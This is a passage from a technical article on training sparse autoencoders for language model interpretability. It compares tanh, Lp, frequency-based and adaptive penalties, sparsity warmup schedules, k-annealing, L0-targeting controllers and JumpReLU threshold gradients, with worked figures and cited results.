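For λ = 1, g = 5 and q = 0.5, the tilt is 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees. It is larger for weak features and for features that often occur together.

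The Pythia-70M experiment fits this account. When the researchers fine-tuned the decoder columns without the penalty, the average cosine similarity between the old and new columns was 0.983, which corresponds to a rotation of about 11 degrees. The columns for weak and frequent features rotated the most. The experiment did not measure how often features occurred together, so it doesn't test the formula.

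Evidence from Gated SAEs is mixed. The last term of their loss uses the shrunken gate values. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term train the decoder on GELU-1L, performance fell. Their later norm-weighted version for Gemma 2 9B also lets this term train the decoder, but its frontier was similar to the original's.

Tilted directions could affect more than reconstruction. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) suggests that shrinkage may lead ReLU SAEs to learn less faithful features than TopK SAEs, which would help explain why their SAEBench results differ. It also offers a simpler explanation, that ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately.

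A penalty on activation size can also make feature directions more reproducible. Where very large activations dominate one direction, a TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one aligned feature or several partly aligned ones. For example, two columns at 60 degrees on either side of that direction, each with an activation of 1, add up to a vector of length 1 along it. One aligned column produces the same vector with a single activation of 1, so its L1 penalty is half as large. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs, the features became more similar across random seeds, even in the parts of their columns outside the dominant direction.

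## Penalties that flatten out for strong activations

An L1 penalty has the same slope at every activation size, so it shrinks strong activations by as much as weak ones. A penalty that is steep near zero and almost flat for large activations still pushes weak activations to zero but leaves strong ones at nearly their full size.

Let u be the length of a feature's contribution to the reconstruction, g its true strength and P(u) the penalty. For a single feature, the loss (g − u)² + P(u) levels out at

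u = g − P′(u)/2

where P′(u) is the slope of the penalty. The shortfall is therefore half the slope. With L1 this is always λ/2, but with the other two penalties below it falls as u grows.

| Penalty | Formula | Slope | Slope near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λu | λ | λ |
| Lp, with p between 0 and 1 | λu^p | λp u^(p−1) | no upper limit |
| tanh | λ tanh(cu) | λc (1 − tanh²(cu)) | λc |

The slope of the Lp penalty falls slowly. With p = 0.5, it is 0.5λ at u = 1 and still 0.25λ at u = 4. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1, so a tanh penalty never exceeds λ per feature. The constant c determines how soon the penalty levels off.

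Anthropic's default values since January 2025 are λ = 20 and c = 4, which give:

| u | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 68.5 |
| 1 | 19.99 | 0.107 |

An activation of u = 1 falls 0.054 short of the feature's true strength of 1.054, a loss of about 5%. An L1 penalty with the same slope at zero would subtract 40 from every activation.

A feature with a small shortfall can still increase the total loss. In this example, keeping the feature adds almost 20 to the penalty and removes only 1.1 from the squared error. The loss is lower with the feature off unless g is above √20, or about 4.5. But gradient descent follows only the local slope, so an activation that has already reached 1 can stay there. Near zero, the penalty's slope is 80, so an activation there will not grow unless g is above 40. The outcome therefore depends on where training starts, which is a reason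 to begin with a weak or L1-like penalty.

An L1 penalty needs λ = 8.9 to switch off the same features, those with g below 4.5. It would then cut a strength of 5 to about 0.5, while the tanh penalty would leave it almost unchanged.

Statisticians have long used penalties of this kind in regression. *A Short Note of Comparison between Convex and Non-convex Penalized Likelihood* (2025) compares the Lasso with two of them, SCAD and MCP, whose slopes fall to exactly zero for large coefficients. In a simulation with ten nonzero coefficients, the Lasso found the right number only with a penalty so strong that its estimates became inaccurate, while SCAD and MCP found it without losing accuracy. *Nonconvex Latent Optimally Partitioned Block-Sparse Recovery via Log-Sum and Minimax Concave Penalties* (2026) points out that a penalty that keeps growing, such as a logarithm, reduces the bias on large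 coefficients but does not remove it. The Lp penalty also keeps growing, whereas tanh is bounded and its remaining bias quickly becomes negligible.

### Anthropic's first tanh penalty

Anthropic reported on a tanh penalty in February 2024. The team suspected that shrinkage was one reason its SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than it had hoped. It wrote the penalty as (A/B) tanh(Bu), which has the same slope at zero as an L1 penalty with λ = A. In this notation, the 2025 default is A = 80 and B = 4.

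The new penalty improved both L0 and loss recovered at once, often by a wide margin, though the team published no figures. But the features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that were active too often. There were many more of these than with L1, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of inputs. Neither varying A and B over a wide range nor making several small changes to the architecture fixed the problem, so the team set the method aside.

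Anthropic had no firm explanation for the frequent features. One idea was that L1 works partly because it penalises strong activations. Each time it is active, a feature that contributes a vector of length 10 incurs a penalty of 10λ under L1, but at most λ under λ tanh(cu). Using one frequent feature to represent a direction that is strongly present on many inputs therefore incurs a much smaller penalty under tanh than under L1. In the simplest version of this idea, the total pressure towards lower activations is what matters. A strong enough tanh penalty should then have removed the frequent features, but it did not.

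In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a related argument about penalties on the number of active features. The average L0 is the sum of the features' frequencies, so one feature active on half of all inputs adds as much to the penalty as 500 features active on 0.1% each. A tanh penalty is close to a count once contributions are strong, so it doesn't discourage frequent features either. However, this can't fully explain the difference from L1, because the L1 penalty is also the same for one frequent feature as for 500 rare ones if the activations are equally strong.

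### Penalising frequency directly

Smith and colleagues changed the penalty so that frequent features cost more. If q_i is the fraction of inputs that activate feature i, their penalty has the form

λ Σ q_i (1 + q_i/q_0)

With q_0 = 0.1, the penalty for a feature active on 0.1% of inputs is 1% larger than under a plain count, and the penalty for one active on half of all inputs is six times as large. In JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most of the high-frequency features and had little effect on the rest. Reconstruction at a given L0 became slightly worse, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

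Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model explain each feature and then predict its activations from the explanation. The new penalty tended to score higher than the plain count when they weighted the scores by how often each feature was active, but there was no clear pattern when they weighted features equally. They were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement overall, because it might split one frequent, uninterpretable feature into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

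A forum post, *experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity*, combined a frequency penalty with a smooth approximation of L0. Without the frequency penalty, the approximation could leave 50% or more of the features dead, with a squared error a few times higher. When ordinary L1 replaced the approximation and the frequency penalty was kept, the error was similar but L0 was about twice as high. The flatter penalty therefore seems to have helped, but only together with the frequency penalty. A commenter objected that feature frequencies of 0.2 were very high and could mean that single features mixed several meanings.

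High-frequency features may not always be a fault. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies 21 features in the model's last layer that are each active on more than 10% of tokens and raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. They made up 20% of the features that were this frequent in that layer. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most frequent features have a partner that points in the opposite direction and is never active at the same time. The frequent features spanned a similar space across random seeds, although the individual features differed, which suggests that at least some of them reflect real structure in the activations. Neither result comes from the 2024 tanh SAEs, so the frequent features in those SAEs may still have been as uninformative as they looked.

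### The return of tanh with learned thresholds

Anthropic returned to tanh in January 2025 with the penalty

λ Σ tanh(c f_i ‖d_i‖)

The biggest change was switching the SAE's activation function to JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero below a learned threshold. The recipe also multiplied each activation by its decoder norm, changed the initialisation, added a small loss that helps inactive features recover, and raised λ throughout training.

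The norm weighting alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The first tanh SAEs came before Anthropic dropped the unit-norm constraint, so their decoder columns probably had length 1, which means the weighting had no effect.

The threshold changes what the penalty does. Suppose a feature has a column of length 1 and a threshold of 1. Whenever it is active, it contributes at least 1, where the penalty is already 19.99 and the slope is at most 0.107. The steep part of the curve therefore no longer affects any active feature, and the penalty is nearly constant at 20 for each one. Most of the pressure towards sparsity must then come from the substitute gradient at the threshold.

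It is doubtful that thresholds alone solve the high-frequency problem, because Smith and colleagues found many frequently active features in JumpReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the number of active features. However, the substitute gradient trains only the thresholds in their SAEs, while Anthropic also uses it to train the encoder.

No published ablation shows which change made tanh usable. Anthropic says it had not extensively ablated its decisions. Its January 2025 update gives no feature frequencies, so it is unclear whether the frequent features had disappeared. Other researchers have still used the recipe, including for the JumpReLU SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).

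### Lowering p during training

An Lp penalty with p well below 1 is closer than L1 to a count of active features, but it is harder to train with. Its slope grows without limit as an activation approaches zero, so an activation that is almost zero gets pushed down however useful the feature might be. An informal experiment on Pythia-70M in early 2024 used p = 0.5 from the start. Compared with L1, this improved reconstruction at most sparsity levels, mainly by bringing the reconstructed vectors closer to the right length, but it did worse below an L0 of about 15. Lowering p to 0.25 gave worse results than 0.5.

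*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) introduced p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty (p = 1) and gradually lowers p. In early experiments, training with a low p was more likely to get stuck in poor solutions. They kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 training steps and then lowered it linearly to 0.2. Training lasted about 36,600 steps (300 million tokens in batches of 8,192), so p was falling for nearly three quarters of it.

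Changing p also changes the size of the penalty. For activations below 1, f^p grows as p falls, so a λ that suits the end of training is too weak at the beginning. Karvonen and colleagues found that keeping λ constant in this way was worse than keeping p constant. They therefore adjusted λ each time p changed:

λ_new = λ_old × Σ f_i^(p_old) / Σ f_i^(p_new)

The sums run over all features in a set of recent batches. This keeps the total penalty the same at the moment of the change but shifts it from strong activations to weak ones.

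For example, if two activations are 0.01 and 0.5, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 raises the sum in the penalty from 0.51 to 0.807, so λ must fall to 63% of its old value to keep the total penalty the same. The penalty's slope then becomes 3.2 times as steep at the weak activation and falls to 45% of its old value at the strong one.

### Results on board games and language models

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, one trained on transcripts of chess games and the other on transcripts of Othello games. Researchers already know many of the concepts that a good dictionary for these models should contain, such as the presence of a knight on f3. To measure coverage, Karvonen and colleagues found the feature that best detected each concept and averaged the F1 scores of these features. F1 is a combined measure of false alarms and misses.

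SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty, in coverage and on the usual frontier. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs, although Gated SAEs recovered more of the chess model's loss. The two methods reduced shrinkage by a similar amount. The relative reconstruction bias γ, which is below 1 when outputs are too small, was about 0.98 for chess SAEs and 0.80 for Othello SAEs, so shrinkage depended heavily on the activations.

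P-annealing also beat L1 on a larger language model, but newer methods did better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained seven kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. Below an L0 of 100, p-annealing reconstructed activations better than L1 but worse than Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Between 100 and 500, most of the other methods performed about equally well, but p-annealing and L1 still lagged.

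P-annealing consistently beat Gated SAEs on feature absorption, although Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better. Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For instance, a feature for words starting with S might miss a few such words that have their own features.

### Adaptive elastic net SAEs

A penalty can also treat features differently while staying linear in each activation. Chaudhry and colleagues took this approach in May 2026 with the adaptive elastic net SAE. Its loss is

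½ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i f_i + λ₂ Σ f_i²

Each feature has its own weight w_i. To set it, the SAE keeps a running average a_i of the feature's activation, including the inputs where it is zero. With a_ref for the mean of these averages among the top 5% of features,

w_i = (a_ref / a_i)^γ, limited to between 0.01 and 10

The exponent γ, unrelated to the reconstruction bias above, is 0.5 in the main language-model runs. A feature then has a weight of 1 if its average equals a_ref, 0.5 if its average is four times a_ref, and 10 if its average is a hundredth of a_ref or less.

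This rule could kill a useful feature that starts slowly, because a low average raises its penalty, which lowers the average further. All penalty weights therefore stay at 1 for the first 4,000 steps. In the Pythia-70M runs, they then changed linearly to their adaptive values over the next 2,000 steps.

The average depends on both how strongly a feature activates and how often. A feature that activates at 5 on one input in 1,000 has an average of 0.005, while one that activates at 0.5 on one input in ten has an average of 0.05. The first feature's penalty weight is 3.2 times as high, even though it activates more strongly. The method therefore reduces shrinkage for features with a high average activation, not for strong activations as such.

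The last term in the loss is an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the activation. When columns overlap, splitting the activation between them reduces this penalty. For two identical columns, one activation of 2 adds 4λ₂ to the loss, but two activations of 1 add only 2λ₂ and give the same reconstruction. The term also shrinks activations slightly, so for a single feature the best activation becomes (g − λ₁w_i)/(1 + 2λ₂). Without this term, many runs with adaptive weights collapsed to almost no active features. With the L2 term but uniform weights, L0 stayed above 200.

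Chaudhry and colleagues compared the method with TopK on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features and three seeds, and on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features. A feature counts as dead if it stays inactive for 10,000 training steps.

| Model | L0: TopK / adaptive | Dead: TopK / adaptive | Variance explained: TopK / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16.0 / 18.2 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 68.0% / 63.2% |
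| Pythia-70M | 32.0 / 33.9 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 76.0% / 71.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 128.0 / 127.5 | 12.0% / 3.1% | 90.4% / 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 / 34.5 | 88.0% / 55.4% | 50.5% / 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 / 68.8 | 80.2% / 45.0% | 58.0% / 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 / 125.8 | 80.3% / 39.3% | 65.6% / 46.9% |

TopK reconstructed better in every row, even where the adaptive SAE used more features per input. The gap was largest on Llama at an L0 of about 32, where the adaptive SAE had nearly four times as many live features but explained less than half as much variance. The adaptive SAE had fewer dead features in every row but the first, but it had an advantage on this measure because the TopK SAEs were trained without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead features.

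The adaptive SAE did win on both measures in a synthetic test where the true directions overlapped heavily. At an L0 of about 32, it explained 66.5% of the variance and left 41% of features dead, compared with 54.7% and 96.5% for TopK. When the directions were nearly perpendicular, it reconstructed slightly worse than the other methods.

The paper gives no shrinkage result for the adaptive method at the low L0 where its plain L1 SAEs had the most shrinkage, so the two can't be compared directly.

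The adaptive SAEs also spread their activity more evenly across features. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 128, the most active 10% of features accounted for 48% of activity, versus 86% for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to heavier penalties on more active features, but their formula penalizes those features less. The L2 term might be the cause instead, since it rewards sharing activation among overlapping features, but they did not test this.

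It is also unclear whether the more evenly used features are better. At an L0 of about 32, a high-percentile measure of overlap between decoder columns was higher for the adaptive SAE than for TopK on Pythia (0.63 against 0.33) but lower on Llama (0.14 against 0.31). The paper marks higher values as better for Pythia but lower values as better for Llama. It does not test whether people find the features easier to interpret.

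## Raising the sparsity penalty gradually during training

At the start of training, decoder columns point in random directions and explain very little of any input. A full-strength sparsity penalty this early can switch a feature off before it becomes useful. Many training recipes therefore raise the sparsity coefficient λ gradually from zero, which is called sparsity warmup.

### How a strong penalty kills features early

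Take an input of length 10 and a unit-length decoder column whose cosine similarity with it is 0.2. If no other feature is active, giving this feature an activation a changes the loss by

a² − 4a + λa

At λ = 5, any activation above zero raises the loss, so the best activation is zero. At λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5, and while the feature is active, the squared error turns its decoder column towards the input. Once their cosine similarity reaches 0.9, activating the feature lowers the loss even at λ = 5, where the best activation is now 6.5. With the full penalty from the first step, the feature would never have reached that similarity.

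Once a ReLU feature is off on every input, its decoder column stops being updated along with its encoder weights, because the column's gradient is proportional to the feature's activation.

Under Anthropic's scaling of the inputs, the dot product of an input and a random unit-length column roughly follows a standard normal distribution, which allows a rough estimate for a whole dictionary. Suppose the encoder weights start equal to the decoder columns and the biases start at zero. Each feature is then active on about half of all inputs. While the reconstruction is still close to zero, the gradient raises an activation only if the dot product is above λ/2. At λ = 5, it does so for about one in 80 of the inputs that activate the feature. Averaged over all inputs that activate the feature, the gradients of the squared error and the penalty cancel at λ = 1.6, and any higher λ pushes the encoder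 bias down.

This break-even value falls as other features learn. When the remaining error is a fraction v of the inputs' squared length, the break-even value for a feature that still points in a random direction is about 1.6v. Once the other features explain 90% of the squared length, it is about 0.16. Warmup therefore mainly protects features that learn their directions while the error is still large. These numbers are only a guide, because real activations are not spread evenly over all directions.

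### Anthropic's account of dying features

In February 2024, Anthropic offered an explanation for why most features in its very wide SAEs from 2023 activated extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, had found that the encoder weights of these features all pointed in nearly the same direction, even across random seeds, while their decoder columns looked random.

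Anthropic found that these features put almost all their encoder weight on a few language model neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. It suggested that the features had never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a feature activates, the gradient lowers its activation, which drives its weights on most neurons towards zero.

The weights on the weakly active neurons remain because they help keep the feature off. These SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the input, which leaves each of those neurons with a nearly constant nonzero value. If that value is 0.05, an encoder weight of −2 lowers the pre-activation by 0.1 on every input, just as lowering the encoder bias by 0.1 would.

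Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty was killing features before they learned a useful direction. It called this a "potential account" and confirmed some of its implications on larger models, but gave no figures. The evidence, which concerns where the encoder weights end up, is consistent with features dying early but doesn't show that a weaker penalty at the start would have prevented this.

Warmup also can't prevent every kind of feature death. In SAEs trained on AlphaFold3, many features are inactive before the first training step. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used warmup for the original Gated SAEs, but many features at layer 20 still died.

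### Published warmup lengths

Linear warmup over the first T_w training steps sets λ at step t to

λ(t) = λ_final × min(t / T_w, 1)

If warmup takes up a share w of training, the average λ over the whole run is λ_final (1 − w/2).

Published values of w range from about 0.5% to 100%. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe raises λ over the first 5% of training, which lasts 200,000 steps by default. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised it over the first 10,000 steps of runs on 8 billion tokens. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe raises λ throughout training, as do Beattie and colleagues for their ReLU SAEs on image models. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations built from known features, raises λ over the first third of training for L1 SAEs.

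| Recipe | Warmup steps | Share of training | Average λ / final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 10,000 | 5% | 97.5% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Depends on run length | 100% | 50% |
| Beattie and colleagues, November 2025 | About 6,100 | 100% | 50% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026 | About 65,000 | 33% | 83% |

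With Anthropic's default final values, λ averages 4.875 in the 2024 recipe (final value 5) and 10 in the 2025 recipe (final value 20). The 83% figure for SynthSAEBench assumes that λ stays constant after warmup, but in practice an automatic controller then adjusts it.

The two warmups that take up the smallest shares of training both last 10,000 steps. Their shares differ tenfold only because the 2024 Gemma runs were about ten times as long. The ramp for the image models lasts the whole run but has fewer steps than either, though it covers more inputs because its batches are larger. If warmup is meant to give features enough updates to find a direction, the number of steps is more informative than the share of training. The share shows how much training remains at the final λ.

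Learning-rate warmup is a separate technique. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also start the learning rate at 10% of its full value and raise it over the first 1,000 steps. This makes all updates smaller but doesn't change the balance between the squared error and the penalty.

### A ramp that lasts the whole run

In Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, the learning rate stays constant for the first 80% of training and then falls linearly to zero. The table below shows how training proceeds with the default λ of 20 and learning rate of 0.0002. The last column gives the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps as a fraction of the total for the run. This roughly measures how much the weights can still change, since Adam moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate.

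| Training completed | λ | Learning rate | Learning still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0002 | 44% |
| 80% | 16 | 0.0002 | 11% |
| 90% | 18 | 0.0001 | 2.8% |
| 95% | 19 | 0.00005 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0% |

λ reaches 20 only as the learning rate reaches zero, so the SAE does almost no learning at its nominal penalty. If each step counts in proportion to its learning rate, the average λ is 9.0, or 45% of the final value. The same calculation gives 97% for the April 2024 recipe. For Beattie and colleagues, whose learning rate follows a cosine curve down to zero after a short warmup, it gives about a third.

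The end of the ramp may therefore have little effect on which features survive. Under Anthropic's tanh penalty, a feature is worth keeping only if its strength is above about √λ. This cut-off rises from 4.24 when training is 90% complete to 4.47 at the end. Features with strengths between these values fall below it only when less than 3% of the learning remains, so the finished SAE may be slightly denser than one trained for a long time at λ = 20. This difference is calculated rather than measured.

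### Arguments for and against a long ramp

A long ramp gives features more time to grow. This matters especially under Anthropic's tanh penalty, where a contribution close to zero can grow only if the feature's strength is above 2λ. A feature of strength 5 can therefore grow from near zero only while λ is below 2.5. In a run of 200,000 steps with a final λ of 20, λ reaches 2.5 at step 25,000 with a full-length ramp, but at step 1,250 with a 5% warmup. A feature that has grown by then is on the flat part of the penalty, where a higher λ hardly shrinks it. This estimate ignores learned thresholds and overlap between features.

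In the January 2025 recipe, Anthropic also initializes the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features activate on each input, which it believes is important for avoiding dead features. The rising λ can then gradually reduce the number of active features.

Comparisons of dictionaries trained with different penalties also give some support to starting with a weak one. The gradient pursuit experiments described earlier suggested that a weak penalty produces better decoder columns, even if the final code has to be very sparse. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results at other sites and in larger models. The team suggested training SAEs with a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reducing it afterwards, for example by keeping only the largest activations. A long ramp also moves from dense codes to sparse ones, but the decoder columns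 keep changing during the ramp. The experiments didn't test whether columns learned under a weak penalty stay good as λ rises.

The main argument against a long ramp is that the decoder columns may need a long time at the final objective to converge. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed TopK SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the decoder columns kept becoming more similar between runs for over 1,000 epochs, eventually reaching an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.73. If L1 or JumpReLU SAEs behave similarly, a ramp that lasts until the end of training leaves no time for this convergence at the final λ. But the TopK SAEs had no penalty coefficient to raise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ramp makes the columns less reproducible.

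A full-length ramp also makes runs harder to monitor and extend. Halfway through, λ is only half its final value, so L0 and loss at that point don't reliably predict those of the finished SAE. If training continues after the ramp ends, L0 could fall further, because the SAE has not yet had sustained training at the full penalty. With a 5% warmup, the loss function stays the same for the remaining 95% of the run, which makes progress easier to follow.

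### Evidence on warmup length

There seems to be no published ablation of warmup length for SAEs. Anthropic introduced both its 5% warmup and its full-length ramp together with other changes, so neither recipe isolates the effect of warmup.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that dead features were not a problem in their L1 SAEs as long as λ rose linearly at first. They don't give figures for runs without warmup. Their JumpReLU SAEs, which penalize the number of active features instead, started at full penalty and also had few dead features. Warmup may therefore matter less when the penalty does not directly shrink activations, although the JumpReLU SAEs' initial thresholds and weights could also explain why few features died.

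The closest numerical comparison comes from recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time. In *Occam's Gates*, Raiman and Sidor (2015) trained such networks with a gate between 0 and 1 that controlled how much of each word entered the network. An L1 penalty on the gate values encouraged the network to use fewer words. They worried that a strong penalty at the start of training would close all the gates.

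One study compared a constant λ with a linear and a quadratic increase. The quadratic increase keeps the penalty low for longer, so its average during the ramp is a third of the final value, compared with half for the linear increase. The linear increase improved results over a constant λ by 1% on sentiment analysis and by 7% for recall on paraphrase detection. These results support increasing λ gradually but don't identify the best ramp length. The study's gates use a sigmoid function, which always lets some gradient through, so a nearly closed gate can recover more easily than a dead ReLU feature.

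Results from one SAE recipe may not carry over to another. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its earlier improvements no longer helped after it changed other parts of training. Google DeepMind tested some of the training changes Anthropic listed in February 2024 and adopted only one, turning off Adam's gradient averaging. A useful test of sparsity warmup would therefore vary its length within several recipes and report both L0 and the number of dead features.

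### Lowering k in TopK SAEs

TopK SAEs have no λ to raise, but they can start with a large k and lower it. Makhzani and Frey (2014) did this in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, before SAEs were applied to language models. They trained networks on images, using only the k most active hidden units for the reconstruction.

With a small k, such as 15 on MNIST's handwritten digits, the same few units can keep being selected from early in training, because only selected units receive gradients and improve. Makhzani and Frey compare this to k-means clustering, where each group of inputs gets its own cluster centre. Units that die early under L1 do so for a different reason, since here no penalty pushes the unselected units down.

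Makhzani and Frey's remedy is to start at k = 100, lower k linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and keep it there for the second half. The average k over the whole run is about 36. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, for example, the average feature would be active on 10% of inputs at the start and 1.5% at the end. They report that this schedule let them train all the hidden units even when the final k was low.

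Llama Scope, the suite of 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, also lowers k gradually, under the name k-annealing. An advantage of lowering k over raising λ is that researchers know the number of active features at every step. The MNIST schedule also leaves half of training for the final objective, unlike a λ ramp that lasts the whole run.

Low values of k can still cause problems in modern SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more dead features in BatchTopK SAEs at a low L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. Many of these features activated occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into poor solutions. Gradually reducing k might help avoid this, but they trained with a fixed target and did not test it.

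### Adjusting λ automatically to reach a target L0

With a fixed schedule for λ, researchers learn the L0 only by training the SAE, so comparing methods at the same L0 may take many runs at different values of λ. A controller avoids this by measuring L0 during training and adjusting λ to bring L0 to a chosen target.

The controller in SynthSAEBench multiplies the usual coefficient by a number m, so the penalty's actual weight is λm. After each batch, it updates m in five steps, where L is a smoothed L0, R is its smoothed rate of change and L* is the target:

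1. Set L to 0.99 times its old value plus 0.01 times the L0 of the current batch. This averages out noise over roughly 100 batches.
2. Set R to 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the latest change in L.
3. Check whether L is moving towards the target. If it is, set the gain g to 0.01, and otherwise set it to 1.
4. Compute the size of the adjustment, Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 |L − L*| / L*).
5. Multiply m by 1 + Δ if L is above the target, or by 1 − Δ if it is below. Keep m between 0.01 and 100.

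The tanh in the fourth step has nothing to do with the tanh sparsity penalty. It limits each change in m to 0.03%, however far L0 is from the target. For a target of 25, the controller responds as follows if the conditions stay the same for 1,000 steps:

| Smoothed L0 | Direction of L0 | Δ | Change in λm over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Steady or rising | 0.000289 | +34% |
| 30 | Falling | 0.00000289 | +0.3% |
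| 25.25 | Steady or rising | 0.00003 | +3% |
| 20 | Falling | 0.000289 | −25% |

If L0 is stuck at 30, the controller raises the penalty by about a third over 1,000 steps. As soon as L0 starts to fall, the controller almost stops raising the penalty. Otherwise, the penalty would keep growing while the SAE was still responding to earlier increases, and L0 could fall far below the target. If L0 falls below 25 and keeps falling, the controller lowers the penalty at nearly full speed.

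The pause can also slow L0's approach to the target, because the controller makes only tiny changes while L0 is moving in the right direction, however slowly. Even at the controller's full speed, raising m from 1 to 100 takes more than 15,000 steps. The benchmark's standard runs last about 195,000 steps, which leaves plenty of time for the controller to act.

For L1 SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn on the controller only after the warmup, which takes the first third of training. During the warmup, many more features than the target are likely to be active, so a controller could raise λ early and defeat the warmup's purpose. During the last third, the learning rate falls to zero, so L0 responds less and less to changes in λ. Most of the adjustment therefore has to happen in the middle third. For JumpReLU SAEs, the controller starts immediately, with an initial coefficient of 1 and no warmup.

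With the controller, researchers can compare architectures at closely matched L0, but training determines the final λ, so they can't set it directly. Another approach, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested for JumpReLU SAEs, is to build the target L0 into the loss.

Researchers still have to choose the target L0. In experiments on synthetic data, *Sparse but Wrong* found that an SAE with too low an L0 can mix components of correlated features and reconstruct its inputs better than an SAE with the correct, separate features. When the target is too low, better reconstruction can therefore be a sign of worse features, and a controller that reaches the target exactly would not reveal the problem.

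## Training thresholds directly: L0 penalties and the bandwidth

L1 and the flatter penalties all stand in for the quantity researchers want to limit, the number of active features. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed how to train an SAE on that number itself. Each feature gets a learned threshold θ and uses the JumpReLU activation function on its pre-activation z:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

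The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The threshold removes weak pre-activations without shrinking strong ones. Suppose a feature's pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 0.5 when its concept is absent and between 2 and 3 when it is present. A ReLU feature would activate on many inputs that lack the concept. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 would stop this, but it would also reduce the correct activations to between 1.5 and 2.5. A JumpReLU feature with θ = 1 would stay off when the concept is absent and keep the full activation when it is present.

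The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. Squared error alone trains the encoder and decoder, so nothing in the loss pushes activations to be too small. TopK SAEs also train the encoder and decoder on squared error alone, but they control sparsity with the TopK rule instead of learned thresholds.

### Why the average loss has a gradient

On a single input, the threshold θ has no useful gradient. Suppose a feature has a decoder column of length 1 and a pre-activation equal to the true strength of its concept. If the strength is 2 and θ = 1, the feature is active, the error is zero and the loss is λ. Raising θ doesn't change the loss until θ reaches 2, where the feature turns off and the loss jumps from λ to 4.

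Across many inputs, these jumps happen at different thresholds, so the average loss changes smoothly. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average loss is

θ³/6 + λ(1 − θ/2)

The first term is the squared error on inputs below the threshold, and the second is the penalty on inputs above it. The derivative with respect to θ is (θ² − λ)/2, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 1, the average loss falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.67 at θ = 1, then rises to 0.81 at θ = 1.5.

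The same reasoning works for any feature i. Let π_i be its pre-activation and p_i the probability density of π_i over the dataset. Raising θ_i by a small amount δ affects only the inputs whose pre-activations lie between θ_i and θ_i + δ, which make up a share p_i(θ_i)δ of all inputs. On each of them, the reconstruction loses the vector θ_i d_i. If e is the error while the feature is active, the squared error rises by

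I_i = ‖e + θ_i d_i‖² − ‖e‖² = 2θ_i d_i·e + θ_i² ‖d_i‖²

The penalty falls by λ on the same inputs. Adding the two effects and dividing by δ gives the gradient:

d(average loss)/dθ_i = (E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] − λ) p_i(θ_i)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write I_i as 2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂) and count a feature exactly at its threshold as half active, which gives the same value.

The expectation E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] is the average rise in squared error from switching the feature off on inputs at the threshold. Gradient descent lowers the threshold when this average is greater than λ, because those activations reduce the error by more than the penalty they add, and raises it when the average is smaller. The threshold settles where the two are equal. In the example with evenly spread strengths, I_i = θ² and the density is 1/2, which reproduces the derivative above.

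The density p_i(θ_i) affects how fast the threshold moves but not which way. If no inputs lie near the threshold, it doesn't move at all. The feature in the first example, with θ = 1 and no pre-activations between 0.5 and 2, has a zero gradient at any λ.

### The straight-through estimator

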